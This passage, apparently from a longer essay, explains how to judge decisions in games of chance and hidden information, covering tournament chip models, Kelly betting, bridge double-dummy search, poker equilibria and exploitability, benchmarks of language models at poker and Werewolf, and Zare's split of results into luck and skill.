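0.55 × 8.67 + 0.45 × 4 = $6.57 million.

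The bet increases the player's expected chips by 10% but reduces their expected prize money by $100,000. To break even in prize money, the player would need to win 57.1% of the time. The third player, who isn't in the bet, sees their expected prize money rise from $6.67 million to $7.33 million whoever wins.

Gilbert (2009), in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, proved that this holds generally. Under the model, a fair bet of chips between two players always lowers both players' expected prize money and raises everyone else's, as long as someone still in the tournament will get less than second prize. This is because the tournament winner takes all the chips but only part of the prize money, so each extra chip is worth less than the one before. The theorem fails when three or more players are in the bet. In Gilbert's counterexample, four players compete for three equal prizes,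 and two players with very few chips both improve their chances by making the same even bet against the leader.

The model leaves out skill, seating position and the rising forced bets, so its accuracy has to be tested. Kim (2025), in *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model*, tested it on 33,478 players' positions at the end of a tournament day. The model predicted winnings better than assuming that players would finish in order of their chips. With ten or fewer players left, the quarter with the most chips won more than predicted, by about 0.56% of the prize pool, and the quarter with the fewest won less, by 0.44%. Kim concedes that the statistical tests treat players in the same event as independent, which they are not, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

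If the error comes from the model, its advice is slightly too cautious, because it undervalues what a player can win by gambling and overvalues what is left after losing part of a stack. But the error could also come from differences in skill, since good players tend to have large stacks. Gilbert mentions skill as a possible explanation for a similar pattern in earlier data. In the example above, we could confidently say whether a bet is a mistake if it wins 51% of the time, but not if it wins 56% of the time.

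### Averages, ruin and the choice of scale

A player can turn down the 55% bet without disliking risk, because doing so maximises their average prize money rather than their average chips. Whether players should maximise an average at all is a separate question, most disputed when bad luck can put someone out of the game for good.

Imagine a gambler with $1,000 who can make ten even-money bets, each with a 55% chance of winning. Staking everything every time gives the highest average final amount of any plan, about $2,594. But that average comes entirely from a 1-in-395 chance of ending with $1,024,000, and the other 99.7% of the time the gambler ends with nothing. Staking a tenth of the money each time gives an average of only about $1,105, but the gambler can't go broke. Most people would choose the second plan and would not agree that it was a mistake.

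A player can go broke making only fair bets. In the classical result that Diaconis and Ethier start from, two players bet one unit at a time on flips of a fair coin until one of them is broke. A player with $1,000 facing an opponent with $9,000 goes broke 90% of the time, although the expected value of the player's money stays at $1,000 throughout.

Part of the disagreement is about how many bets the result should cover. If the table limits bets to $100, a gambler who goes broke early misses profitable bets later, so even one who cares only about average money has a reason to protect the bankroll. The rest is about attitude to risk. The Kelly criterion, a betting rule, maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which in this example means staking a tenth of the bankroll. Over a long enough run, it almost certainly ends ahead of a plan that always stakes some other fixed share. That is a good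 reason to use it if you want to be ahead most of the time, but a gambler who values the second million as much as the first has no reason to maximise the average logarithm. Either attitude fits the definition of good play, which doesn't specify which result counts.

When the designer of a game-playing program chooses a scale for measuring results, they decide which sacrifices the program should make. In bridge, for example, the declarer (the player trying to fulfil a contract) needs nine of the thirteen tricks to make three no-trumps. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives the scores as +400 for nine tricks, +430 for ten and −50 for eight. Suppose one line of play always takes nine tricks, and a second takes ten tricks 80% of the time and eight otherwise. The second line averages more tricks than the first (9.6 against 9) but fewer points (334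 against 400).

Cazenave and Ventos had their program maximise the probability of making the contract, which they call "not optimal but reasonable". This can lead to a different choice from maximising the average score. If the second line takes ten tricks 95% of the time, it averages 406 points, more than the line that always takes nine, but a program that maximises only the probability of making the contract will still choose the certain nine. In many bridge matches, the organisers convert the scores into International Match Points, which reduce the effect of a single freak deal on the total.

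Kim points out that most AI research on poker has treated each hand as a separate game starting from identical stacks, mainly for convenience. A program built that way learns to win chips, so it would make the 55% bet with three players left. Suphx's designers had to deal with the same gap in mahjong, between winning a round and finishing well overall. A developer who trains a program on one scale and reports its results on another will record some of its correct decisions as errors.

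### Judging by the hidden cards

After choosing which result counts, we must decide what the player could have known. On the last betting round of Texas hold'em, a player sees two private cards and five shared ones. A single opponent could hold any of 990 two-card hands from the other 45 cards. These 990 situations form one information set: the player cannot tell them apart, so must treat them all the same way. In chess, each information set contains only one position.

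If h stands for one possible deal, the value of action a at information set I is

Q(I, a) = Σ P(h | I) × Q(h, a),

where the sum runs over all the deals in the set. P(h | I) depends on the opponent's policy as well as on the cards, since an opponent who would have folded a weak hand earlier is less likely to hold one now. Judging by hindsight replaces the whole sum with the single Q(h, a) for the deal that turned out to be real.

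Suppose a poker pot holds $100 and your opponent bets another $100. Your hand beats only a bluff, and from the betting so far you correctly estimate a 40% chance that your opponent is bluffing. Calling is worth 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = $20 on average and folding is worth nothing, so calling is the better play. But someone who grades the call after seeing your opponent's cards will mark it wrong 60% of the time.

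| Policy | Mistakes in 100 hands, by hindsight | Total cost of those mistakes | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | 60 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Always fold | 40 | $8,000 | $0 |

Counting mistakes by hindsight ranks the worse policy first, but adding up their cost ranks the two policies correctly, because the $2,000 gap in cost is exactly the difference in profit. Hindsight can therefore be useful over a large number of hands, provided we average what the errors cost rather than count them. But the lowest total anyone can reach is $6,000, so even a perfect player would appear to lose $60 a hand through mistakes. From the hindsight verdict on a single hand, we learn only which cards the opponent had.

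The most famous definition of a poker mistake uses hindsight. In *The Theory of Poker*, the professional player David Sklansky states what he calls the fundamental theorem of poker. Your opponents gain whenever you play a hand differently from how you would have played it if you could see their cards, and they lose whenever you play it the same way. The same holds in reverse for their play against you. The theorem is valuable as advice because it explains why disguising your hand helps. Opponents who misread your cards will make more of these mistakes.

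Sklansky's definition has the problem shown in the table when it is used to grade decisions. Your call against a 40% chance of a bluff is a mistake by this definition more often than not, and you could avoid such mistakes only by seeing your opponent's cards. The definition also applies to one hand at a time. It always counts a bluff against a strong hand as a mistake, but a player who never made that mistake would never bluff, and observant opponents would stop calling when that player bet a good hand.

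The theorem can also fail when more than two players are in the pot, as Sklansky acknowledged. Suppose there is $600 in the pot, with one card to come and no betting after it. You have the best hand and bet $100. One opponent, who wins with 9 of the 42 unseen cards, calls. A second opponent, who wins with 4 other cards, has to decide whether to call.

- If the second opponent calls, the call loses about $14 on average, so it is a mistake.
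- The same call also lowers your own expected return by about $7, from $629 to $621.
- The first opponent gains the whole $21.

Poker players know this as Morton's theorem. Your opponent made a mistake, and somebody else got the money.

### Solving each deal separately

Hidden cards also make it hard for a program to work out the right play. Programs came to beat people at chess by searching ahead and scoring the positions with a value function. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that, until recently, this method was limited to games in which nothing is hidden. Bridge programmers got round this limit by having their programs search as if all the cards were visible.

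Players call bridge with all four hands visible "double dummy" because ordinary bridge already has one exposed hand, the dummy, which belongs to the declarer's partner. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011) describes a program that used double-dummy analysis to choose its cards. The program dealt the unseen cards at random many times, each time to fit the bidding and play so far. It then solved each deal as if all players could see all four hands, added up the results for each possible card, and played the card with the highest total. This worked so well that every competitive bridge program switched to search.

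The program's flaw is in how it values each deal, although averaging over possible deals appears to be what the formula for Q(I, a) requires. Cazenave and Ventos illustrate the flaw with a hand in which the dummy has the king, jack, ten and seven of spades and the declarer has the ace, nine, eight and six. The only high spade they are missing is the queen. The declarer can win all four spade tricks by trapping the queen, but how to do that depends on which opponent has it, and a wrong guess usually loses a trick.

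A double-dummy solver plays one way when the queen is on the left and the other way when it is on the right, so it reports four tricks in every deal. A real player's chance of taking four tricks is about 50%. This error is called strategy fusion, because the solver combines different strategies for different deals into one that no player could follow. *Optimizing αμ* (2021) explains that a real player has to make the same move in every deal of an information set.

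To simplify, suppose the queen is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose also that the declarer can instead play a line in other suits that works 80% of the time wherever the queen is.

| Plan | Success if the queen is on the left | Success if it is on the right | Double-dummy average | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play now for the queen on the left | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Play now for the queen on the right | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
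| Wait, then guess | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Use the other suits | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The program waits because it calculates a 100% chance of success, but waiting succeeds only 50% of the time, and the alternative would succeed 80% of the time. If b is the later choice, double-dummy analysis computes Σ P(h) max_b Q(h, a, b), with a separate best b for every deal. The player must choose one b for all deals, so can get only max_b Σ P(h) Q(h, a, b). The first value is never smaller than the second, and the gap is largest for plans that rely on a future guess. Ginsberg notes that a program like this assumes a postponed guess will always succeed, and that it never suggests a play whose purpose is to gain information. Human experts often play the other suits first to learn how the cards lie before guessing about the queen. The solver gives these plays no extra value for the information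 they reveal, because its calculation already uses the location of every card.

It also undervalues plays that depend on what an opponent doesn't know. In another of Cazenave and Ventos's hands, the program may throw away a king because a defender who could see all the cards would always capture it with the ace, even though a real defender might not play the ace in time.

These faults do less damage than one might expect. Ginsberg judged that GIB played its cards at expert level even before he added techniques to correct them. If every plan involves the same guess, the method overrates them all equally and still picks the best. In 2021, however, *Optimizing αμ* put the best bridge programs closer to good amateurs than to professionals, and attributed this partly to strategy fusion. Double-dummy analysis is even less suitable for grading people, because a declarer would lose marks on half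 of all two-way guesses, and for taking the 80% line whenever it failed.

The obvious fix is to make the program choose one move for all the deals together. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996), a study of search algorithms for bridge, includes a method that does this. But the program can still go wrong if it simply picks the move with the best average at each point. Cazenave and Ventos give an example with three equally likely deals, in which the declarer may reach a choice between a line that wins only in deal 1 and another that wins in deals 2 and 3, so the second looks twice as good.

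The example assumes that the defenders can see all the cards. Earlier in the play, they can either let the declarer reach this point or steer to a position where the declarer wins only in deal 1. If the declarer intends to choose the line for deals 2 and 3, the defenders will let the declarer reach this point in deal 1 and steer away in the other two, so the declarer will never win. A declarer who intends to choose the line for deal 1 wins a third of the time whatever the defenders do. The algorithm that Cazenave and Ventos propose therefore records which deals each line wins, and averages over the deals only after allowing for the defenders' choices. The right play at an information set can depend on which deals the opponents would allow to reach it.

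## Good play against which opponents

The right play for the declarer in that example depends on what the defenders will do. The same is true for a poker player facing a bet. The call against a 40% chance of a bluff was worth $20 only because the opponent bluffed that often. If the opponent had bluffed 20% of the time, the same call would have lost $40 on average, and opponents can change how often they bluff at any time. To grade the call, a judge has to decide whether the player should have prepared for the opponent at the table or for the one who could do the most damage.

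### A policy that cannot lose on average

Rock-paper-scissors has no cards or dice, which isolates the opponent's effect. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and Ben plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against him, Ann's paper is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per round, while rock is worth 0 and scissors −0.25. A best response is the policy with the highest expected value against a fixed opponent, so Ann's best response to Ben is to always play paper.

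If Ben notices, he can switch to scissors and win every round. Ann can prevent this by choosing each action with probability one third. Whatever Ben does, he then wins, draws and loses equally often, so she averages zero. If Ben plays the same way, neither can gain by changing alone, so their policies form a Nash equilibrium.

The exploitability of a policy is how much it loses, relative to equilibrium, against the opponent best able to punish it.

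| Ann's policy | Average against Ben's usual play | Average against the best punisher | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% rock, 40% paper, 30% scissors | +0.025 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors (copying Ben) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |

A safe policy of this kind exists in every finite game with two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). John von Neumann proved this in 1928, fifteen years after Ernst Zermelo had dealt with games in which nothing is hidden, according to *Heads up limit poker is solved* (2017). If R is Ann's expected result, π her policy and σ Ben's, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that

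max_π min_σ R(π, σ) = min_σ max_π R(π, σ).

On the left, Ben learns Ann's policy before he chooses his own. On the right, Ann learns Ben's first. When both players can randomise, knowing the other's probabilities gives neither an advantage, provided the other has chosen those probabilities well. Knowing that the other player is about to play rock, however, would help.

Schmid shows why an equilibrium policy is safe in these games. When Ann and Ben both play an equilibrium, Ben is already playing his best response to Ann. Because the game is zero-sum, this gives Ann the lowest average result her policy can get, so she does at least as well if Ben plays any other way. One seat may be better than the other, as in heads-up poker, but the two seats' values add up to zero. A player who follows an equilibrium and plays both seats equally often therefore can't lose on average to anyone.

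### Mistakes of value and mistakes of frequency

Provost and colleagues divide mistakes in such games into two types. A value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is playing an action from the equilibrium policy too often or too rarely. Rock-paper-scissors allows only frequency mistakes, because all three actions are worth zero against an equilibrium player.

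Suppose a poker pot is $100 and your opponent is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent can bet $100 or check (decline to bet). Your hand beats only the worthless one, and you can't raise. At equilibrium, the opponent bets with every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones, so a third of the bets are bluffs. Calling is then worth 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = $0, the same as folding. You call half the time, which makes a bluff worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = $0 to your opponent, the same as checking.

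The table gives your average winnings per hand, including the $100 pot when your opponent checks a worthless hand. The opponent in the middle column always bets strong hands but bluffs too often, so 40% of their bets are bluffs.

| What you do when facing the bet | Against an equilibrium opponent | Against an opponent whose bets are 40% bluffs | Against the best punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call half the time | $25 | $25 | $25 |
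| Always call | $25 | $33 | $0 |
| Always fold | $25 | $17 | $0 |

All three policies earn the same against the equilibrium opponent. Always calling costs money only when fewer than a third of the opponent's bets are bluffs, and always folding costs money only when more than a third are. The opponent who best exploits these mistakes therefore never bluffs a player who always calls, and bluffs with every worthless hand against a player who always folds. Folding an unbeatable hand, by contrast, would be a value mistake, because it gives up $200 each time against any opponent.

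A match against an equilibrium player therefore measures only value mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always played rock would score zero on average against an equilibrium player and look perfect. A program's average loss to an equilibrium player is a lower limit on its exploitability, since the opponent that best exploits it would win at least as much.

Language models make both kinds of mistake in poker. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, misread about 2% of its starting hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. GPT-4 once described a board with three fives as five of a kind. These errors lead to value mistakes. GPT-5.3 also re-raised an opening raise only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An attentive opponent could fold most hands when GPT-5.3 re-raised, but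 the program it was playing doesn't adjust to its opponents and so never took advantage.

Measuring exploitability exactly would catch such habits, but it is rarely possible in a large game. The calculation has to cover every situation a player can face, and Schmid puts the number of these information sets in no-limit hold'em at about 6 × 10^161. Researchers instead fix the policy and train a second program to beat it. This can underestimate exploitability, because the second program may miss the best attack. It is also expensive when the policy is a language model. At the price Provost and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4, a million practice hands would cost about $380,000.

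Exploitability also doesn't fully describe a player's strength. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Each loses every game to the opponent that best exploits it, so they have the same exploitability, though few people would call them equally good.

### Safety or profit

In the poker example, always calling earns $8 a hand more than the equilibrium policy against the opponent who bluffs too much, and $25 a hand less against one who never bluffs. If those are the only two possible opponents, always calling earns more on average when you are more than 75% sure that you face the one who bluffs too much.

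Becoming that sure takes a lot of evidence. By the earlier sample-size formula for win rates, distinguishing a 40% bluffing rate from 33% at the 95% level takes about 200 bets of the same kind. A player normally sees the opponent's cards only after calling, and the opponent may have changed strategy by the time the player has seen enough bets. This is the main argument for playing an equilibrium policy against strangers. The argument is even stronger for a program that anyone can play against, because people can take their time searching for its weaknesses.

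The opposing argument is that a safe policy can miss chances to win more. Ann's equilibrium policy wins nothing from Ben on average, and would still win nothing on average if he played rock every time. A professional playing weak opponents wants to win as much as possible from them, and has little reason to worry about a perfect opponent who isn't there.

Rock-paper-scissors exaggerates this drawback, however. Players of a complicated game make value mistakes all the time, and an equilibrium policy profits from these without studying the opponent. GTO Wizard AI, the near-equilibrium program that Provost and colleagues used, won at least 16 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), adjusted for luck, from every language model they tested. That is more than three times a strong professional's usual edge.

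Players can also compromise between safe and exploitative play. In the first table, leaning slightly towards paper earns a tenth of the available profit at a tenth of the risk. Li (2026) built on this idea with CEO-Poker, a poker program that estimates how the opponent plays and moves between a safe policy and an exploitative one. It did not defeat Slumbot, a strong near-equilibrium program.

Closeness to equilibrium seems the better default for judging a program when its future opponents are unknown. If the goal is to predict who will win the most money from a known group, the right measure is average winnings against that group, even if the winner is highly exploitable. Using one kind of ranking as if it were the other leads to mistakes.

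### Ten language models playing one another

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranked models by what they won from each other. Game Arena is a platform on which Google DeepMind and Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, test language models on chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. Ten leading models as of February 2026 played heads-up poker. Each of the 45 pairs played 20,000 hands, 900,000 in total, and played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time.

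The experiment tested whether the models would adapt to their opponents, so a model could see all the earlier hands in each block of 100, including the cards its opponent had folded. The prompt, written with help from professional players, instructed the model to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from that strategy to exploit an opponent's habits.

The last two columns in this table show how each model responded, as the big blind, when its opponent opened with a raise.

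| Model | Average winnings (bb/100) | 95% interval | Re-raised | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +47 | 40 to 54 | 35% | 8% |
| o3 | +30 | 22 to 38 | 34% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | +27 | 15 to 39 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | 12 to 24 | 12% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +13 | 6 to 20 | 16% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5 | 0 to 12 | 16% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 | 29% | 24% |
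| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −19 to −11 | 6% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19 | −27 to −10 | 31% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 | 18% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record against all nine opponents, winning 57% to 76% of its matches against each. Grok 4 came third on average winnings but had a winning record against only three of its opponents. It made much of its profit by winning heavily from weak opponents, and it beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches. A win record doesn't include how many chips changed hands in each match, so Grok 4 may have won chips overall from opponents that beat it in most of their matches.

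The weakest player has a large effect on a ranking like this. The ten results add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of all the losses. Each pairing makes up a ninth of a model's average, so winning an extra 90 bb/100 from GPT-5 mini would raise that average by 10 bb/100. Only about 3 bb/100 separated o3 from Grok 4. Without GPT-5 mini, the order near the top might well have been different, even if the other models had played as before.

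### The same models against a near-equilibrium program

The 5,000-hand matches against GTO Wizard AI described earlier come from the GTO Wizard Benchmark, which Provost and colleagues published in March 2026. They adjusted the results with AIVAT, which removes much of the luck without biasing the score. Four years earlier, GTO Wizard AI had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands.

After the adjustment, GPT-5.3 had the best score, losing 16 bb/100. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 31, Kimi K2.5 lost 41, and GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136. A simple program lost 65 by folding whenever it could.

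Three models played in both studies. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Against nine other language models | Against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27 (15 to 39) | −60 (−75 to −45) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 (12 to 24) | −22 (−32 to −12) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 (−19 to −11) | −30 (−38 to −23) |

Grok 4 finished 42 bb/100 above Gemini 3 Pro in the first study and 30 below it in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, since the first is over six standard errors and the second is over three. Allowing for the margin of error, Grok 4 did no better against GTO Wizard AI than the program that always folds.

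Grok 4's style may explain this. It re-raised far more often than any other model, even with its worst hands, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its success mainly to exploiting weaker opponents. The same habit would lose heavily against a program that rarely folds the wrong hands. Gemini 3 Pro folded too much, which loses a steady amount against almost any opponent but seldom loses a big pot.

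We would expect this if one study rewards profit from the field and the other penalizes value mistakes, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

| | Game Arena | GTO Wizard Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the start of each hand | 100 big blinds | 200 big blinds |
| Memory | Earlier hands in the block, with all cards shown | None |
| Strategy in the prompt | Play an equilibrium strategy, but exploit the opponent's habits | Maximise expected value against a near-equilibrium program |
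| Explanation required | Step-by-step reasoning in poker terms | One or two sentences |
| Legal actions | Model works them out | Prompt lists them |
| Model settings | Each provider's defaults | High reasoning for Grok 4 |
| Hands per model | 180,000 | 5,000 |

Any of the first six could have changed how the models played. Doubling the stacks doubles the most a player can lose in a hand, which probably hurts an aggressive player more than a cautious one. Memory may have helped Grok 4 find its opponents' weaknesses, but the model had no memory when it played GTO Wizard AI. To find out how much the opponent matters, someone would have to run the ten models against GTO Wizard AI with Game Arena's stacks, prompt and memory.

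Newer models did somewhat better. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17. According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model had beaten the program as of about June 2026. AI companies have since replaced all the models named here, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

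### Giving a language model expert advice

Li and colleagues suspected that language models have learned plenty of poker theory but apply the wrong parts of it during play. Their system, PokerSkill, uses an ordinary program to read the cards and betting, classify the situation, and look up advice that experienced players wrote for it. The advice covers 12 situations before the shared cards appear, about 60 betting patterns after that, and 23 hand classes.

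The program also gives each hand an attack budget and a defence budget, which limit how much betting the hand can support. If B is the starting budget and w(a) is the pressure of an earlier bet a, measured by its size relative to the pot, the amount left is

B − Σ w(a).

The language model can therefore keep betting or calling for several rounds with a strong hand, but soon has to stop with a middling pair. It chooses among the actions that remain.

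Each version played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. These are luck-adjusted scores in bb/100, each with one standard error. The ordinary-prompt score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Provost and colleagues.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
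| PokerSkill's rules with no language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The advice cut the models' losses by about half or more, though the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. It is less clear how much the models added to the advice. When PokerSkill ran without a language model and always took the first action on its list, it did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. Adding GPT-5.5 improved its result by 7.5 bb/100, or about 2.6 standard errors. The improvements from adding the two Claude models were smaller and could easily be luck.

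All three combinations lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had, and Li and colleagues call the result expert-level play. The result is good evidence that the models made fewer or smaller value mistakes. It doesn't establish that they would beat Slumbot, because player A can lose less than player B to the same opponent and still lose to B. We also don't know whether an opponent who studied PokerSkill's published rules could exploit them.

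### Games with more than two players

The proof that equilibrium play is safe relied on Ben's best result being Ann's worst. This is no longer true in games that aren't zero-sum or that have more than two players. Schmid's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossroads and each can stop or go. A driver who stops gets 0, and a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1. If both go, they crash and lose 100 each.

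"Ann goes and Ben stops" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is "Ben goes and Ann stops". In a third, each driver goes with probability 1/101. If Ann follows the first equilibrium and Ben follows the second, both go and each loses 100, even though each has played an equilibrium policy. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's equilibrium policy is safe whichever equilibrium the other follows.

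Chicken becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero. Ann and Ben still face the same choices and the same danger, so being zero-sum is not enough to make equilibrium play safe in a three-player game.

Morton's theorem showed a similar problem in poker, where one opponent's bad call cost that opponent $14 and you $7. Two opponents could cost you more by working together, since a Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains a player can make by changing strategy alone. Equilibria are also much harder to compute with more players. Schmid sees no agreement on what should replace equilibrium as the standard of good play in these games.

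Programs can still play multiplayer games well, as Pluribus showed in 2019 by reaching a superhuman level in poker. But the main evidence of their strength has to come from results against particular opponents, and these results can vary a lot. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ranks 17 models that played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 came first, as it did in Game Arena, but was only marginally better than Grok 4.1 Fast, whereas the gap between them in Game Arena's two-player matches was 66 bb/100. The number of seats, the other models at the table and luck could all have contributed to the difference.

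### Ratings that allow for roles

In some games, the players also have different roles. Game Arena's version of Werewolf has eight players. Two are secretly Werewolves, who choose a victim every night. The other six try to identify the Werewolves and vote them out by day. One of the six is the Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and another is the Doctor, who can protect someone.

The village and the Werewolves don't have equal chances of winning. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight parts in 500 games under standard rules, the village won 73% of the time. The Seer could announce itself at once, and the Doctor could then protect it every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the rules to prevent this, and the village's win rate fell to 57%. Even with that smaller advantage, a model that was a Werewolf in 40% of its games instead of the expected 25% would have an overall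 win rate about two percentage points lower because of its role assignments alone.

They first calculated each model's win rate in each role, v(model, role). They then treated the comparison of models as a game in itself, with three imaginary players. Two of them each pick a model, A and B, and the third picks a role. The first player scores

v(A, role) − v(B, role),

the second scores the negative of that, and the third scores its absolute size. If A wins 60% of its games as Seer and B wins 52%, the scores are 8, −8 and 8 percentage points. The third player thus has a reason to pick roles in which the models differ most, so a model can't get a high rating by doing well only in roles that everyone plays equally well.

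The rating comes from an equilibrium of this imaginary game. A Nash equilibrium might put all its probability on a single role, which would make the ratings depend on chance results in that role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore used a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator suggests a choice to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the suggestion. They chose the one that spreads its probability most widely over models and roles. A model's rating is its average margin over the opponents and roles drawn from that equilibrium.

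Eight models from the February 2026 selection played 31,472 games. Gemini 3 Pro, which lost money at poker, came first with a rating of 0.1 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash followed at −0.4, GPT-5.2 at −1.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 at −1.3. Grok 4, which came third at poker, was seventh at −5.3, and GPT-5 mini was last again at −6.8. Like average winnings, the ratings depend on which models are in the pool, because adding or removing one can change the equilibrium.

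Ordinary Elo ratings ranked the eight models in the same order as ratings that account for roles, probably because luck in role assignment evens out over so many games. Accounting for roles separated the leading models more clearly, however, and showed some of their weaknesses. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, who has to persuade the village of what the Seer has learned without becoming the Werewolves' next victim.

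## Splitting a result into luck and skill

The Werewolf ratings account for one kind of luck, the role each model gets at the start of a game. In most games, dice or cards keep affecting the result after the start. With a value function, we can assign a number to each random event and each decision, and if the values are exact, these numbers add up to the result of the game.

### Zare's equation

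Zare (2000) relates a game's result to the luck and skill in it with one equation:

Final − Initial = Net Luck + Net Skill.

The final value is the score at the end of the game, such as +1 for an ordinary win or −2 for losing a gammon, and the initial value is the equity at the start.

To derive the equation, take one turn of a backgammon game between Ann and Ben. We need three equities, all from Ann's side and all assuming perfect play from then on. V is her equity before the roll. M is her equity after the roll if the player whose turn it is makes the best move. V′ is her equity after the move that player really makes. Then

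V′ − V = (M − V) + (V′ − M).

The first bracket is the luck in the roll. The second is the effect of the move, which is zero if the move is perfect, negative if Ann makes a mistake and positive if Ben does. *A Measure of Luck* (Zare, 2000) gives an example in which a player's equity is +0.3, a good roll allows a move worth +0.5, and the player chooses one worth +0.4. The luck was +0.2 and the effect of the error was −0.1, so the equity rose by 0.1.

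The equity at the end of one turn is also the equity at the start of the next. When we add up all the turns, every equity between the first and last cancels, which gives Zare's equation.

Suppose a game starts even, and Ann gives up 0.2 points through errors while Ben gives up 0.5. Ann's net skill is +0.3. We can calculate her net luck without looking at the rolls by subtracting her net skill from her result, which gives +0.7 if she wins one point and −1.3 if she loses one.

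If neither side makes errors, the total luck in a match doesn't depend on the route to the result. In another of Zare's examples, a player trails 10–0 in a match to 11 and has a 3% chance of winning. If the player loses the next game, that counts as 3 percentage points of bad luck. If the player fights back to 10–10 and then loses, the comeback counts as 47 points of good luck and the last game as 50 points of bad luck, so the total is again −3. Few players would feel the two matches were equally unlucky, and Zare accepts that the measure doesn't capture how luck feels.

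### Why luck averages zero

Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways. Ann's equity before the roll, V, is the average of M over those 36 cases, so her luck, M − V, averages zero. This is true for experts and beginners alike, because M is calculated using the best move, whether or not the player finds it. It is also true of every roll, whatever came before it, so the total luck over a game averages zero too.

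Real equities come from imperfect programs, so we should measure a roll's luck by subtracting the average of the program's values after each possible roll, rather than its value before the roll. Suppose a program values a position at 0.2, but half the rolls lead to positions that it values at 1 and the other half to positions that it values at −1. If we subtract 0.2, a good roll is worth +0.8 and a bad one −1.2, so the average player would seem unlucky. If we subtract the average of the later values, which is zero, the luck is +1 or −1. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues proved in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* that with this correction each luck term averages zero for any value function, however poor.

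Players can use the same fact to test whether a program cheats with the dice. A program that cheats this way will show too much luck over a long series, even if no number comes up too often. Many people accused the free versions of Jellyfish, a backgammon program, of cheating, but Zare reports that unbiased estimates showed nothing unusual.

Although luck averages zero, the better player has good luck in more games. If Ann gives up 0.2 less than Ben in every match, and a match counts +1 or −1, she wins with luck of +0.8 and loses only with luck of −1.2. For these to average zero, she must win 60% of the time:

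0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.

She is slightly luckier than her opponent in 60% of matches, and unluckier by a larger margin in the other 40%. *No bugs, just a question* (Shaw, 2022) quotes an analogy that Timothy Chow calls Unfair Football. A ball moves left and right at random until it crosses a goal line, but it starts nearer to one goal. Each movement is fair, yet one team usually wins, and the winner is always the team that had more of the movement in its favour. A losing player who notices that the opponent only wins by being lucky may keep playing, believing that luck must even out.

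This helps explain why dice luck predicted the winner so much better than error rates did in freerangestats.info's matches. When two players make errors of similar size, the winner nearly always needs some net luck, so knowing who was luckier is almost enough to tell who won.

### Nature as a player

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, use a more general version. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) starts with two people who each pick numbers for a fair lottery. One wins a million dollars, although both choices had the same expected value. To separate the choice from the draw, the paper treats the randomness as the moves of an imaginary agent called nature, whose policy is the game's probabilities, known or unknown.

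Let π be a reference policy and V its value function. The agent's advantage for action a in state s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

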